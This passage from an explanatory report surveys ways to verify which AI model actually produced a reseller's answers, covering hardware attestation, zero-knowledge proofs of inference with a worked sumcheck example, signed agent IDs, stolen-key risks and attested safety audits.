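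Attestation also requires the customer to trust the chip maker. According to Song, the customer has to trust its master keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to eavesdropping, among other things. Song adds that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that attestation on the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more for resellers than for most uses of attestation, because a reseller with an interest in cheating may have physical access to the machine.

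Some sellers already offer attested services. Phala's *Anthropic* (2026), a sales listing for Claude Opus 5, advertises a receipt for each request, an attestation report for the gateway and Intel's protected virtual machines. A gateway report could show that the software forwarding requests passed a question to Anthropic unchanged and returned the reply, which would be good evidence that the reseller hadn't swapped in another model. On its own, the report doesn't measure the parameters of the model that answers.

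### Cryptographic proof of the computation

A mathematical proof can replace trust in the chip maker. The maker of a model first publishes a commitment to its parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a commitment as a short fingerprint that locks a large piece of data, so that nobody can change the data afterwards. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed parameters produce this output from the customer's request. The customer can check the proof without having the parameters, and a zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about them.

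The sumcheck protocol is a widely used way to check a calculation in less time than it takes to do it. It lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up, and most of a model's work consists of adding up products.

Suppose a prover claims that four numbers, 3, 1, 2 and 4, add up to 10. The formula f(x, y) = 3 − x − 2y + 4xy gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1, and it can also be evaluated at other values of x and y.

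1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, where 4 + 2x is 14. The prover sends f(5, y) = −2 + 18y. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are −2 and 16, add up to 14.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, where −2 + 18y is 124. It then asks the prover to open the commitment at that single point and accepts the claim if f(5, 7) is 124.

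A prover who claimed the sum was 11 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The prover would then have to keep making false claims until the check against the commitment exposed them. Checking a sum of four numbers takes two rounds, and a billion numbers take only 30.

The provider does much more work than the customer because its computers must account for every intermediate number in the calculation. The proving systems have improved quickly. The table combines figures that Xia and colleagues collected with those in Solberg (2026), *Sable*, which introduces a new system and describes Anthropic's FlashProve for comparison.

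| System | Model | Proving speed on one graphics chip | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 tokens per second | Under 200 kB |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 tokens per second | 134.8 MiB |

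Maverick uses only 16.15 billion of its parameters for each token, which is close to the size of zkLLM's model. FlashProve works about 40 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it runs on a newer chip. Attestable's figure comes from the company's own blog, which labels the results alpha.

None of the four proves exactly what a customer of a leading assistant would want. FlashProve hides the model's parameters, as a company like Anthropic would need, but by default each proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a 1,024-token text. At the reported speed, each proof takes one chip about nine seconds, so proving a 500-token reply this way would take well over an hour. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply at once, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the randomness used to choose words, and it doesn't detect when someone has cut a reply short.

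Solberg's system covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's parameters. It therefore suits open models and professional auditors, who can also handle the large proofs. For a model with 32 billion parameters, proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as generating them, and costs about 6.4 cents. At the prices in Phala's listing, the same number of tokens from Claude Opus 5 would cost between 2 and 10 cents, depending on how many were input, so the proof alone would cost about as much as the answer.

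All these systems also prove the output of a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Commercial models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and with the other requests the computer is handling. A proof needs exact integers. Solberg's integer version of Qwen agreed with the normal version on the most likely next token at only 86.3 per cent of positions, and FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the normal one at 6.8 to 9.4 per cent of positions. Unless a company served the integer version to its customers, its proofs would be about a model they weren't using.

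Song's design tries to avoid this by leaving the normal service alone and checking randomly chosen pieces of its work, with an allowance for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 pieces all look right is 1 in 2^105. The chance has to be this small because a dishonest provider could keep preparing proofs in private until one passed, then send only that one. At this setting, the design guarantees nothing about a response in which less than half of the computation is wrong. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would take 691 pieces for each of three kinds of check and about 6.6 times as much computation for proving. Song's prototype needed 450 seconds of a graphics chip's time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the design is a long way from working for a leading assistant.

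A faster method provides less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes committing to a model's internal values and opening only a few of them for inspection. For the same Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds. The guarantee holds only if different models have distinguishable internal values. The researchers tested this condition, but it is least certain for a model trained to resemble the original.

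No commercial assistant appears to send such proofs with its answers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the extra work is 70 to 95 times the original computation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic calls the system "intermediate progress".

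Even if these proofs became practical, they would still depend on Anthropic's signature on the commitment to Claude's parameters. Someone who trained a copy could commit to the copy's parameters and give valid proofs that each answer came from them, but only Anthropic could tell the customer that the commitment wasn't Claude's.

### Identity for AI agents

Proof of identity may be more practical between agents than between people and chatbots, because agents' software can automatically check signatures on every exchange.

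*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. The ID would combine a unique identifier with attributes such as the system's documentation, certifications, past incidents and the company running it. The paper lists three ways such an ID could mislead. Someone could alter it in transit, invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, or attach a genuine ID to a different AI. An encrypted connection prevents someone from altering the ID in transit, and the company's digital signature exposes invented IDs.

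The third case, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing, is a form of impersonation that a signed ID doesn't prevent. A seller could copy the signed ID of a real Claude session and present it with an imitation model's answers. To prevent this, they suggest binding the ID to each output, as C2PA, a standard for recording the origin of media files, does for images. This amounts to signing each response.

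Industry has concentrated on identifying the organisation behind an agent. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation that June. Under the protocol, an agent publishes a card with its name, provider, skills and web address. The publisher can choose to sign the card, which lets a buyer's agent confirm that nobody has altered it since the holder of the key signed it. The signature doesn't prove that the description is true, so a seller could sign a card that promises summaries by Claude and deliver summaries by another model.

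Another method, Web Bot Auth, works in the opposite direction and helps a website recognise its visitors. An agent's operator publishes a public key. The agent's software signs details of each request, such as the site it is visiting and the times between which the signature is valid, and the site checks the signature with the published key. The method uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests by the summer of 2025, and the network company Cloudflare was checking such signatures for the websites it protects. The task force formed a working group to standardise how bots use them. The check keeps out programs that merely claim to be ChatGPT's agent. The signature identifies the agent's operator, but not the model making the agent's decisions.

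Governments are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. The paper asked for comments on applying existing standards to agents and set no requirements. That month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also announced an initiative on standards for agents.

*AICID* (2026) describes a narrower registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record contains a permanent number, the base model and its version, and the human operator responsible. The registry is at the alpha stage. Chan and colleagues point out that ORCID, the numbering system for human researchers, has no reliable way to verify that a number belongs to the person quoting it, and registries for AI systems share this weakness.

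A purchasing agent could therefore already confirm which company it is dealing with, if that company takes part. To confirm which model wrote the summary, it would also need the model maker's signature or one of the stronger proofs.

### If resellers refuse and users don't look

Cai and colleagues regard adoption by providers as the main obstacle to hardware attestation. A dishonest reseller will not voluntarily adopt any of these methods, and an honest one may refuse too. For example, a shadow API that sells the genuine model in a country where the maker doesn't offer it has good reason to remove a signature that the maker could use to trace its account.

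A missing signature is stronger evidence of substitution when signatures are common. Suppose 10 per cent of resellers substitute another model, and none of these can supply a valid signature. If 5 per cent of the honest resellers pass on signatures, about 10 per cent of the unsigned services are substitutes, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of substitution. If 95 per cent of the honest resellers pass them on, 69 per cent of the unsigned services are substitutes. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why the first sellers and buyers to adopt signatures would benefit little except when dealing with one another.

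Secure web connections went through the same stage. Chan and colleagues recount that browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted them together until they became normal, without any central enforcement. Large customers and the makers of agent software could promote signed answers in a similar way, by refusing unsigned ones for payments or medical advice. Until signing is common, a customer who doubts a reseller can use tests such as LINEUP, which need access to the official model but no help from the reseller.

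Most people won't read an attestation report, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that internet users sometimes ignore signs of untrustworthiness. Browsers partly solved this problem by checking certificates themselves and blocking pages that fail. An assistant's app or an agent's software could do the same with attestation reports, but nobody has settled which missing or doubtful details should stop a conversation.

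### If someone steals a key

Someone who stole a maker's signing key could sign an imitation model's answers, and the answers would pass every check until the maker noticed and withdrew the key. Makers can limit the damage by keeping keys in secure hardware and replacing them often, as certificate authorities and banks do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) asks how IDs for agents could avoid the known problems of certificate authorities.

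Keys inside chips are also vulnerable. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract the keys that sign its attestation reports. With such a key, a host could claim to run a protected Llama model while running a different one. The attacker needs skill and possession of the server, so attestation remains good evidence about a large cloud company's data centre but is weaker evidence about an anonymous reseller, like most of those that Zhang and colleagues found.

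Cryptographic proofs are harder to forge. Their soundness doesn't depend on a secret, so an impersonator would have to steal the model's parameters to produce a valid proof, and the answers would then come from the real model.

### What a valid proof leaves out

A customer can receive an answer from the right model under the wrong instructions. For example, a signature from OpenAI on the "Plus 5.6" bot's replies would have correctly identified the model.

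Proofs can cover instructions too. In Song's design, the maker commits to its hidden prompts and its rules for choosing words, along with the parameters. The customer can't read the prompts but can be sure they are the ones the maker committed to. When a third party has built the bot, it helps to know who wrote the instructions. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID might include the system prompt. Because the prompt may contain private material, they would let the company show it to only some parties.

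Proving that a model behaves well is harder, because a genuine model can give bad medical advice and a signature only establishes whose advice it is. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes running safety tests inside protected hardware so that users can verify that the model answering them passed. The tests can run without the maker revealing the model to the auditor or the auditor revealing the questions to the maker, and the researchers have built a prototype. This would give a school some evidence about the assistant it had chosen, which a copy under the same name would lack. The evidence would cover only the behaviour the auditors chose to test.
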